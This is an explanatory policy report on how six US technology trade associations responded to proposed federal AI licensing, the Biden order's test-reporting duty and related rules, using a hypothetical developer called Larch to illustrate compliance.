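# US technology trade associations on mandatory federal AI testing and review before release

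## The six associations and the kinds of rule they were asked about

Since 2023, members of Congress and two presidents have proposed rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Under some proposals, a company would report its safety test results to the government. Under others, it would have to open its model to outside examiners, or wait for official permission, before the public could use it. Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which lawmakers usually define by the amount of computing power used to train them.

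Companies that would have to comply with testing and review rules often respond to them through trade associations, which businesses fund to represent them before Congress, agencies and courts. Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024) reports that as companies grow and run into issues Congress is debating, they want these groups' support and help fighting bills they dislike. This report covers six associations: the US Chamber of Commerce, BSA (the Business Software Alliance), NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and TechNet.

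### Whom the six represent

The US Chamber of Commerce is the only one of the six that is not a technology association. It represents businesses of every kind, most of which would face AI rules as users rather than developers. Large developers also pay to be members. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships* lists the Chamber in the $500,000 to $999,999 payment band for fiscal 2024 and ITI in the $100,000 to $499,000 band.

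BSA represents companies that sell software to other businesses. In a July 10, 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, it named 44 members, including OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic were not on the list. Many of the other members, such as Docusign, Workday and Zoom, are better known for business software than for training frontier models, which probably helps explain why BSA insists that a company's duties should match its role.

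ITI represents a wider range of hardware and software firms. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), its senior vice president told the Senate Banking Committee that ITI represents 80 companies, from chipmakers and cloud providers to frontier labs. The testimony does not list them, but a footnote gives cybersecurity programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of members' work.

TechNet describes itself as a network of technology chief executives and senior executives. In *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a filing to the White House science office, it reported more than 100 member companies with over five million employees. Its staff lobby in Washington and in all 50 states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere have joined, according to TechNet's *Member Announcements*. Senior policy and legal officers of Google and Amazon sit on its executive council.

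CCIA was founded in 1972 and has offices in Washington, Brussels and the United Kingdom. It describes its size by its members' 1.6 million workers and $100 billion in research spending, not by the number of companies. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists people from Google, Amazon, Apple and the satellite company EchoStar. CCIA takes positions in court as well as in Congress, and together with NetChoice has challenged state laws on content moderation.

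NetChoice represents internet businesses and has the most openly ideological programme of the six. Its *About Us* page lists limited government among its principles, and the timeline there shows that it gained a 30th member before it sued over Florida's content moderation law. In a court declaration for *NetChoice v. Bonta*, its general counsel, Bartlett Cleland, named Amazon, Google and Meta as members but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. That list is a poor guide to who has joined recently, because it includes Oath and HomeAway, brands their owners have since retired.

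The table combines these lists with one each from Google and Meta. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* covers the groups that received its policy team's largest contributions in 2025, and Meta gives a representative list for the same year. "Joined" means that TechNet announced the company as a new member, but it may have left since. A dash means that these lists don't establish whether the company is a member.

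| Developer | US Chamber | BSA | NetChoice | CCIA | ITI | TechNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | – | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Anthropic | – | No | – | – | Yes | Joined |
| Cohere | – | Yes | – | – | – | Joined |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| OpenAI | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Joined |

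Google and Meta thus have a voice in five of the six, and the same company's dues may help fund several letters on one bill. Six associations taking the same position are therefore not six independent sources of opinion. Readers also cannot infer a member's view from its association's letter. Meta says that it does not always agree with the groups it belongs to and that membership is not endorsement, and the developers have at times publicly disagreed with each other and with their associations.

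### Developers, deployers and the federal bodies

Almost every association's argument depends on who does what with a model. A developer builds an AI system and a deployer puts it to use, as when a laboratory trains a model and a bank uses it to sort job applications. BSA adds the integrator, a company that modifies the model or builds it into a product before the deployer uses it. It argues that developers know how they trained the model, while deployers know how its use affects people, so a law should require from each only what it can see and control. A deployer's usual duty is an impact assessment, a documented review of the harms that a particular use may cause. This differs from testing a model for dangerous abilities before anyone has chosen a use for it.

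The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one of two Commerce Department bodies that recur in this report, writes voluntary technical standards. These include the AI Risk Management Framework, a general method for finding and controlling the risks of an AI system. NIST also runs a consortium and lists BSA as a member, along with developers such as Amazon and Anthropic, so BSA is involved in the standards work it recommends to Congress.

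The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and works on standards for AI security. In mid-2026, BSA and ITI both asked Congress to codify CAISI, which means writing it into statute so that a later administration could not simply close it. An association can support this without supporting compulsory tests, because a permanent CAISI could continue to test only the models that developers choose to submit.

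### From voluntary standard to licence

An imaginary case makes the possible rules easier to compare. A developer named Larch has trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 operations.

US proposals often set their compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, at 10^26 operations. Larch's model used three times that amount. Here is what Larch would have to do under each kind of rule, from lightest to heaviest.

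1. Voluntary standards. NIST publishes guidance. Larch may adopt all of it, some of it or none, and releases the model when it likes.
2. Voluntary testing. Larch signs an agreement with CAISI and gives its staff access before release. They might try to make the model break into a practice computer network, and they tell Larch what happened. Larch can refuse to take part, and it can release the model whatever the testers find.
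3. Reporting of test results. The law obliges Larch to send the government the results of its own safety tests. The weakness is obvious: unless the law also prescribes the tests, a developer that looks for little has little to report.
4. Third-party audit. Larch must let an outside body check whether it follows its safety framework, the document in which it sets out the dangers it tests for and the precautions it will take. A stronger version also asks whether those precautions are adequate. The auditor reads records and interviews staff, and may never run a test on the model.
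5. Mandatory evaluation. Larch must hand over the model itself, and the government or a body it recognises tests it for dangerous capabilities. Withholding the model breaks the law. A bad result, by itself, does not.
6. Power to block a release. Now a bad result has consequences, because an official or a court can order Larch to hold the model back. If the government does nothing, Larch may go ahead.
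7. Licensing. Larch may not release the model until an agency grants a permit, and in stricter versions it needs the permit before it starts training. If the government does nothing, Larch has to wait.

An understaffed agency would hold up models if they needed a license for release, but would let them through if it only had the power to block them. Many objections to licensing are about slow permits, and they have much less force against a blocking power that the government must use within a fixed time or lose.

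This order is only rough, because an intrusive yearly audit could cost Larch more than a week of compulsory tests would, and one bill can combine several of these duties. Politicians freely use the phrase "pre-deployment review", which means only that the government examines a model before its public release. The phrase can refer to voluntary testing, mandatory evaluation or a power to block release, so a statement for or against "review" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind its author meant.

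A rule's scope matters as much as its strictness. BSA wants any frontier rule to have both a high compute threshold and a capabilities test, so that it covers only models that pose material national security risks. 3 × 10^26 operations would not be enough to subject Larch to such a rule. Someone would also have to show that its model posed those risks. If Larch is the one responsible for showing this, its own tests would determine whether it has any duties.

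Voluntary standards can gain legal force when laws refer to them. *Comment for the Record* (Hedger, 2025), a filing to the White House science office by NetChoice's policy director, quoted a law firm's account of state measures that refer to NIST's framework. According to that account, Colorado's AI law gives companies that comply with the framework a defence against enforcement. The same passage mentions a California bill, which the governor vetoed. Hedger also doubted that AI companies' commitments to the Biden White House were truly voluntary, given the government's leverage over the companies. NetChoice saw a danger in giving voluntary standards legal weight, but TechNet asked regulators to do so by presuming that companies following NIST's framework meet key legal obligations. The framework would remain optional, but companies that ignored it would give up a significant legal advantage.

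States can write rules of all these kinds too, but federal law can preempt, or override, state law. Suppose a state gives Larch three days to report a serious incident and a new federal law gives it fifteen. If the federal law preempts the state's, Larch has fifteen days everywhere. Under floor preemption, federal law overrides only weaker state laws, so Larch still has three days in that state. BSA, TechNet and NetChoice all want one national approach in place of what they call a patchwork, and floor preemption would give them little of that uniformity.

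### How to read an association's statement

Lobbyists choose verbs carefully. When an association says it "supports" a numbered bill, a congressional office can hold it to that commitment. When it "welcomes" a step or an intention, it approves without endorsing the details. When it "looks forward to working with" lawmakers, it is promising further discussion, and often wants changes to the text. In one piece of testimony, Flynn wrote that ITI "supports" five named bills on the export control agency, but would "look forward to working with" Congress and the administration on export controls for chipmaking equipment, where no agreed text existed. Flynn called President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity constructive, which praised an order already signed without committing ITI to a position on any law that might follow.

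BSA's July letter takes a similar range of positions. BSA "supports" machine-readable marks on AI-generated images but "does not support" visible labels. On frontier models, its staff wrote only that they understand that measures "may be appropriate", and then listed conditions. It would be wrong to report this concession as either support for regulation or opposition to it.

NetChoice (2026) headed its testimony on a Connecticut AI bill "in Opposition", but recommended passing the bill's educational provisions separately.

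Joint statements need more careful reading because they contain only what every signatory could accept. In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. CCIA, ITI, TechNet and a fourth group, the Software & Information Industry Association, supported Anthropic in court with the *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026). They argued that the government had skipped procedures set by Congress, but expressly declined to defend Anthropic's contract positions or to judge any AI safety restriction. CCIA's separate statement criticised President Trump more sharply, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech*.

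An association's silence is weak evidence of its position. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* includes the US Chamber, ITI, NetChoice and TechNet, but not BSA or CCIA. BSA and CCIA may have disliked the plan, their members may have disagreed about it, or perhaps nobody asked them in time. In the Anthropic dispute, BSA did not sign the court brief, but nine days earlier it had joined CCIA, TechNet and the software association in a letter to the president. ITI signed the brief but not the letter. Anyone who saw only one of the two documents would have wrongly recorded either BSA or ITI as silent.

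## The 2023 proposal to license advanced AI models

Licensing was the strictest of these rules and one of the first that senators considered. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified with him, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of new drugs. A month later the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. By early September the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had written a framework for a law, with licensing as its first item.

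### What the framework would have required

Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework as a short outline, not a bill. It would have required developers to register with a new independent oversight body if they made sophisticated general-purpose models (such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best) or models used in high-risk situations (such as facial recognition). The senators set no compute threshold, so Congress or the new body would have had to decide which models counted as sophisticated.

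To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit companies that applied. These conditions concern a company's procedures more than its model's results. On this wording, an AI developer has to show that it runs a testing programme, whereas a drug maker has to show that its drug is safe and effective. The outline sets no standard that a model must meet in testing, though Congress could have added one when it drafted the bill.

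Larch, the imaginary developer, would almost certainly have had to register its large general-purpose model. But the outline also leaves open whether Larch would have needed one licence for the whole company or one for each model, how long the body could take to decide, and whether Larch could release the model while it waited. Several arguments against licensing depend on the answers.

A licence would not have shielded Larch from lawsuits either. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted the oversight body to enforce the law and private citizens to be able to sue when a model breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm that courts recognise. They also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. They suggested considering enforcement powers for state attorneys general. The law firm Crowell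 & Moring warned in *Oversight of AI* that letting private citizens sue could lead to a spate of lawsuits.

Besides licensing, the outline includes a public database of models and incidents, access to data for independent researchers, watermarks or similar disclosures on deepfakes, and export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. The oversight body's staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, because the senators worried that the companies might capture their regulator.

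### What the associations said in 2023

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, asked for comments on how government should hold AI developers accountable. Its request covered regulatory requirements such as audits or licensing, and it drew more than 1,440 comments. TechNet and the US Chamber both replied in June, discussing audits but not mentioning licensing.

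TechNet (2023) called mandatory independent audits "premature". It argued that AI auditors lacked established credentials like those of financial auditors, and that the most sophisticated developers' internal audits were far better than anything an outsider could offer. It also warned that forcing companies to open their systems before the market matured could lead to trade secret theft, national security threats and inaccurate reports. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), policy director Michael Richards expressed "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit and said the field still needed research, standards and more practitioners.

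Much of this argument is about timing. If auditors acquire credentials and standards, TechNet's and the Chamber's objections become much weaker, although the worry about trade secrets would remain. Both associations also wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law before it legislated on AI. At the September hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn said she had been working on a privacy law for a decade, so this condition could have delayed AI legislation for a long time.

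We found no 2023 statement by CCIA or NetChoice on licensing, though they may have addressed it in comments to NTIA. ITI did send comments, and those may say more about licensing than its testimony does.

BSA and ITI testified at a hearing on transparency before the Senate Commerce subcommittee on consumer protection on September 12, 2023, a few days after the framework came out. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) notes that the two senators released their plan ahead of this hearing and a Judiciary hearing on AI oversight. Blackburn mentioned that the Judiciary hearing was that same afternoon, so the associations were testifying at the hearing where licensing was not the main topic.

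BSA's chief executive, Espinel (2023), in *Testimony of Victoria Espinel*, told Congress "Do not wait" to legislate and asked it to require risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments for high-risk uses. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether developers and deployers should both have to mitigate risks before release, Espinel agreed completely and added that their duties should differ. ITI was more cautious. Strayer (2023), in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*, wanted Congress to review existing law first and legislate only where it found a specific harm that the law did not cover. Neither association's written testimony mentions licensing AI models.

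Others at the hearing criticized licensing by name. In the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Senator Ted Cruz listed licensing regimes first among proposals he called "extremely onerous". In a letter included in the record, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed "burdensome licensing mandates" until government had exhausted its existing tools. Thierer had served on the Chamber's AI commission but wrote for R Street, so the letter is not evidence of the Chamber's position.

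In written questions after the hearing, Cruz repeated his complaint about licensing and asked ITI's Strayer what worried smaller businesses about the new proposals. Strayer criticised broad definitions, overly prescriptive duties and rules that treat a whole class of technology as high-risk, but he did not mention licensing. The last criticism would apply to most licensing schemes for general-purpose models, though ITI did not say so.

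BSA may have avoided the subject because its members disagreed about licensing. Microsoft supported it and IBM opposed it, and Espinel's testimony lists both as members. This is a guess, and she may have preferred to spend her time on the law BSA wanted.

### Does risk lie in the model or in its use?

The associations' general arguments bear on licensing even where they did not apply them to it. Strayer's main argument was that AI becomes risky in particular uses. The same model can draft emails and screen tenants, and ITI would regulate the screening. Strayer applied this argument to foundation models, which are general models that other companies build products on, in written answers about the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation. ITI thought these models should face the Act's requirements only when used for a high-risk purpose. BSA similarly singled out the use of AI in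 decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, credit and healthcare.

Blumenthal and Hawley partly agreed, since their second group of developers is defined by how the AI is used. The argument for also including the first group, which is not defined by use, is that some abilities are dangerous before anyone has chosen a legitimate use. Altman's example in May was a model that could help create new biological agents. A criminal deploying such a model would not complete an impact assessment, and the developer is best placed to discover the ability beforehand. Strayer himself cited a Homeland Security warning that China would probably use AI-developed malware against American infrastructure, a threat that a rule for tenant screening or hiring would not address.

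The comparisons with drugs and aircraft that supporters of licensing often made are weaker than they seem. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but a general-purpose model has no defined list of uses. ITI made a similar point. Aircraft are a better comparison because regulators certify a design without knowing everything an airline will carry in it, but those regulators also have long experience of how aircraft fail. Strayer warned that government could not implement regulations effectively without specific standards for measuring and evaluating models. In 2023 the lack of such standards was a serious problem for any licence that depended on a model passing a safety test. It was a smaller problem for the framework, which required a testing programme but did not specify the tests, though the public would also have learned less from such a licence about whether the model was safe.

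### Would a licence protect the largest companies?

Cruz feared that large companies were dominating the debate and could bear new rules more easily than start-ups. The Chamber said that audits and assessments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, enough to make some small companies merge or stay out of the market. If a licence required a $300,000 audit, a start-up with a yearly budget of $3 million would spend a tenth of it on the audit, while a developer spending $100 million on one model would add 0.3% to the model's cost. The Chamber also expected developers to pass audit costs on to their customers, many of which are Chamber members.

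Supporters could answer that few start-ups train anything like GPT-4. A small company would not need a licence merely for building a product on someone else's model. This answer covers only the framework's first group of developers. The second would include a ten-person company making facial recognition software, and the outline has no exemption for small firms. On this point, the Chamber's evidence is a stronger argument against the framework's breadth than against licensing itself. A licence limited to the most expensive models would spare most start-ups, at least until training costs fell.

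In his testimony, Strayer cited an estimate that the cost of computing for AI training was dropping by 70% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $30 million after one year and $9 million after two. A rule that kept GPT-4 as the standard for a sophisticated model would therefore cover smaller and smaller companies unless the standard was raised repeatedly.

### Could an agency keep up?

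Thierer made the complaint about speed most fully in his letter. He wrote that developers update some systems weekly or even daily, and that society could not wait months or years for regulators to approve audits that would be out of date before they were finished. He also argued that each approval would give opponents of AI another chance to block it. Cruz pointed to the environmental reviews that federal law requires for major projects, which he said took four and a half years on average and ran to more than 600 pages.

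Whether this applies to the framework depends on whether it would have licensed companies or individual models. If the company held the licence, as a bank holds a charter, it could update its models freely while the oversight body checked its procedures. If every model needed a licence, and every substantial update counted as a new model, Thierer's prediction would be plausible. The senators referred to "companies seeking licenses", which suggests that companies would have held the licences, but they also wanted information on each model. They did not propose a deadline after which applications would be approved automatically, which could have answered much of the objection.

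Supporters of regulation admitted that the agency would lack expertise. Senator Todd Young said at the hearing that government would need far more people who understood AI, and the subcommittee's chair, John Hickenlooper, called the likely cost "staggering". Hickenlooper noted that science and engineering students were looking at high-paying jobs straight out of college, which made it hard for government to compete. Blumenthal and Hawley's conflict-of-interest rules might have made recruitment even harder, since many of the people best qualified to inspect frontier models worked for the companies that built them.

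BSA's alternative also needs experts. Asked which agencies could carry out AI policy, Espinel named six, including the FDA and the highway safety regulator, and said each had expertise in its own field. That approach makes sense for medical devices and cars, but for a general-purpose model, all six agencies could end up hiring people to understand the same system. One specialised body would probably make better use of a small supply of experts.

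### Were existing laws enough?

In 2023 the associations disagreed about whether existing laws were sufficient for AI. The Chamber told NTIA that many existing laws already allowed the necessary oversight, citing a joint statement by four federal enforcement agencies. TechNet listed laws against discrimination in housing, employment and lending, and thought additional oversight there would only duplicate them. Strayer's longer list ran from copyright to product liability and included Section 230, which Blumenthal and Hawley regarded as a gap to close. BSA accepted that existing laws applied to AI but did not think they were sufficient.

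These laws mostly allow someone to act after a harm, or within one sector. A rejected tenant can sue under the Fair Housing Act, but the Act does not let officials examine a general-purpose model before its release. Cruz's own statement further weakens the argument that existing regulators are already equipped for the job. He called the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI an abuse of authority and said that such policing of AI would need new powers from Congress. If he is right, one of the main consumer protection agencies lacks the powers it would need.

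The Chamber's filing contains some support for licensing. When NTIA asked what AI policy could learn from finance, Richards praised the way regulators supervise and examine financial institutions to correct risks "before they can harm consumers". Richards was describing existing rules for one industry and did not propose them for AI developers, but supporters of licensing wanted similar oversight for AI.

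### Would rivals abroad gain?

TechNet told NTIA that 58% of companies in China were using AI, compared with 25% in the United States. It said a proposed six-month pause in AI development would only give foreign competitors time to catch up. Strayer warned that broad, prescriptive regulation could hand America's lead to authoritarian countries, and that cheaper computing would let developers leave places with stifling rules.

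TechNet's figures are about businesses using AI. They don't show how licensing developers would affect that use, let alone the race between American and Chinese laboratories. Strayer's argument is more relevant, but it again depends on details missing from the framework. A company could avoid a licence requirement for training models in the United States by training elsewhere, but moving abroad would not exempt it from a requirement for selling them to Americans, just as a foreign drug maker still needs FDA approval to sell its drugs in the United States. A developer could still lose time to competitors in other markets, and the loss would be serious if the review were long. TechNet, the Chamber, BSA and ITI did not estimate the length of the delay in their 2023 filings and testimony.

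To address foreign competition, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed restricting the transfer of advanced models and chips to adversaries. ITI had reservations about that too. Strayer told the hearing that export controls should do as little damage as possible to American companies' research and revenue. Espinel thought a national AI law would strengthen America's position abroad, because other governments were already writing rules and would listen more to a country that had its own. She was arguing for BSA's preferred law, but the same reasoning would apply to a licensing law that other countries were willing to copy.

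### What became of the framework

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress never enacted the framework, and AGORA's database entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) still listed it as a proposal a year after its release. The two senators later proposed a bill for federal oversight of the most advanced AI systems, which PYMNTS said ran counter to the White House's preference for minimal regulation.

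The term "licensing" stayed in use after the 2023 plan failed. In 2026, critics called a presidential order on review before release licensing by other means. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a House draft that also includes a federal licence, but for the outside auditors that large developers would have to hire.

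## The Biden order's duty to report test results, 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, less than two months after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. In reactions collected by the White House (2023), Blumenthal wrote that the order mirrored the framework. The two differed on licensing, because the order neither required licences nor created a new regulator. Instead, it required developers of frontier models to tell the Commerce Department about large training runs and hand over the results of their own safety tests.

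### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these partly by what they could do, as general-purpose models that performed well, or easily could, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Models met this definition even if their developers added safeguards against misuse.

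Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. A definition based on abilities alone would have been hard to apply to planned models, because a company cannot be sure of a model's abilities before training it.

The order required developers to report their training activities, who held their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. The order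 did not expressly require developers to run tests.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a first mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have replaced the single survey with quarterly reports. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and that all of them had ample resources.

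### What Larch would have filed

Suppose the proposed rule is in force and Larch plans to start its run of 3 × 10^26 operations on September 1. Its computing cluster can theoretically perform just over 10^20 operations per second, which means that Larch must report the cluster too. If the cluster runs at half that speed, training takes:

3 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 10^20) = 6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 69 days.

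Training therefore ends around November 9. Larch then tests the model for three weeks and releases it on December 1. In the table, the dates on which BIS writes to Larch are invented, but the filing dates and time limits come from the proposed rule.

| Date | What happens | What Larch must do |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Quarterly filing date | Nothing about this run, which is more than six months away |
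| April 15 | Quarterly filing date | Email BIS that it plans the run |
| April 25 | BIS sends questions | Answer within 30 days, by May 25 |
| June 2 | BIS finds the answers incomplete | Resubmit within 14 days, by June 16 |
| June 20 | BIS asks for clarification | Reply within 7 days, by June 27 |
| July 15 | Quarterly filing date | Notify BIS of the planned run again |
| September 1 | Training starts | Nothing |
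| October 15 | Quarterly filing date | Report the run in progress |
| December 1 | Larch releases the model | Nothing |
| January 15 | Quarterly filing date | Report the previous quarter's activity |
| January 20 | BIS asks for the test results | Answer within 30 days, by February 19 |

On these dates, BIS might not receive the test results until 80 days after the model's release. BIS could ask for them earlier, but Larch could release the model before answering. If Larch then trained nothing else above the threshold, it would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters and could then stop reporting.

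BIS could also ask about topics not listed in the rule. In an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) noted that companies could face civil and criminal penalties for not complying.

### How the associations received the order

TechNet welcomed the order shortly before Biden signed it, praising its support for worker training, research and cyber defence. BSA (2023) called the order "meaningful action" and said Congress still needed to legislate. Neither statement mentioned the reporting duty.

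In December 2023, BSA's Kate Goodloe described the duty to a House subcommittee as one of the order's "notable and important obligations" (Goodloe, 2023, *Testimony of Kate Goodloe*). She neither supported nor opposed it, but said its effects would depend on how the administration carried it out. She added that, as BSA understood it, no existing model met the threshold. BSA's members may therefore have had little reason to oppose the duty at that point.

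In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023), Tom Quaadman, who ran the Chamber's technology centre, called the order a step towards a risk-based framework but complained that short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for consultation. The White House quoted his praise for the order's priorities in its list of reactions but left out his complaints.

NetChoice rejected the whole order. In its statement *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, vice president Carl Szabo called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme for the wider economy". In a later statement, *Biden's AI Red Tape Wishlist Gets Congressional Oversight*, which seems to concern the hearing at which Goodloe testified, Szabo urged Congress not to go along with the order. He did not single out the reporting duty in either statement.

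Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) noted that Meta, Google and Amazon belonged both to NetChoice and to groups that welcomed the order. The split between associations therefore does not show a split between the largest developers. We found no statement by ITI on the order.

### What they asked BIS to change

The Chamber and CCIA both commented on the proposed rule on October 11, 2024, the last day for comments. Both accepted that developers would have to report but asked for changes to the rule. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) supported the aim of ensuring that these models operate safely and reliably. It asked that reports be due once or twice a year, that developers have 60 days to answer questions, and that the questionnaire be standardized and written in consultation with industry. It also asked for consistent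 guidance on counting computing power and a list of activities that would not count as training.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted companies to report only once a year. In its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Michael Richards argued that BIS had underestimated the work, because each report would need input from computing, testing, business and legal teams. BIS had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year. Richards divided this by 15 companies and called the result, 333 hours, the maximum for each. It is the lowest average, because with fewer companies each would have a larger share of the total, such as 1,000 hours each for five companies.

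Neither figure is large for companies of this size. Even if the true burden were ten times 333 hours, it would occupy fewer than two full-time employees. The associations had a better argument about duplicate reporting. Both asked whether a company would have to keep reporting in detail on a cluster it had already reported, a question BIS could have answered in a sentence.

Reporting frequency mattered more for safety than for cost. If Larch reported its plans for the next six months only each January, it could start training in September and release the model in December before BIS heard about either. A second report each July would give BIS notice before training began. Annual reports would have needed to cover a longer period, which the Chamber did not propose. CCIA's 60 days for answering questions would also have weakened twice-yearly reporting. If BIS sent questions on July 25, Larch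 could answer on September 23, three weeks into training.

Two developers made similar requests. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year, with more time to answer and secure handling of the information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Neither objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

We found no comments on this rule from BSA, ITI, NetChoice or TechNet, though the public docket may contain some. NetChoice (2024) commented on another rule under the same order. That rule would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models. NetChoice supported the goal of protecting the country from foreign cyber threats but warned that parts of the rule could stifle AI innovation.

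### The Defense Production Act argument

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 lets the president require reports and inspect records as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether they were reliable and secure.

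Critics replied that Congress had never approved such a use. Chilson (2024), a researcher at the Abundance Institute, told a House committee that the order imposed new burdens without authorisation from Congress. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule, calling it an abuse of the Act.

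Bullock conceded that the use was new. Past surveys under Section 705 were mostly one-time studies of a single industry, whereas BIS wanted reports indefinitely. But the Act does not forbid continuing surveys, and its definition of national defence includes homeland security. Presidents of both parties have used the Act outside military production, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

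Bullock has the better argument on the wording, at least for a duty to provide information. The critics' case is strongest on the questions about dangerous abilities. Studies of industrial capacity normally cover what companies can supply, but BIS also wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS justified this by the need to prepare for misuse by adversaries, which is a plausible reading of "homeland security" but goes well beyond measuring industrial capacity. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the reports but urged Congress to authorise them explicitly, which would have removed the doubt.

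The associations hardly used this argument. NetChoice complained that Biden was expanding presidential power but did not mention the Act in its two statements on the order. The Chamber invoked the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, but it did so to warn about the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It did not dispute BIS's authority in its comment on the rule. CCIA welcomed BIS's promise to keep the information confidential under Section 705.

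### Trade secrets

The Chamber and CCIA wanted BIS to store the reports securely and exempt them from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The proposed rule already treated the reports as confidential. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence.

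That protects companies' information from publication better than from theft. BIS would have held several developers' accounts of how they guard their models, and it proposed to receive notifications by email. CCIA reasonably asked for a safer method and for limits on how much BIS collected. Both problems had practical solutions, and neither association treated them as a reason to abandon reporting.

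Reporting was also less risky for developers than the outside audits TechNet had opposed in 2023. The listed topics included who held a model's weights and how they protected them, but not the weights themselves. Developers could still worry about what BIS might ask later, because the list was open-ended. OpenAI's request for standardised questions addressed that problem more directly than a promise of confidentiality would.

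### A step towards approval

The reporting duty gave officials no power to shut down AI investments, though NetChoice's Szabo warned that the order put any such investment at risk of being "shut down at the whims of government bureaucrats". A developer could break the law by failing to report or to answer BIS's questions, but not because its model did badly in a test. The order and the proposed rule set no safety standard for release, and a developer did not need a reply from BIS before releasing a model.

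The warning is more credible as a prediction. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it said the information would be vital to ensuring AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". Bullock, who supported the rule, called it an important first step in regulating frontier models and noted that most of the more ambitious proposals would also require government to collect safety information. Officials who had spent years reading test results would be better prepared to run a licensing system.

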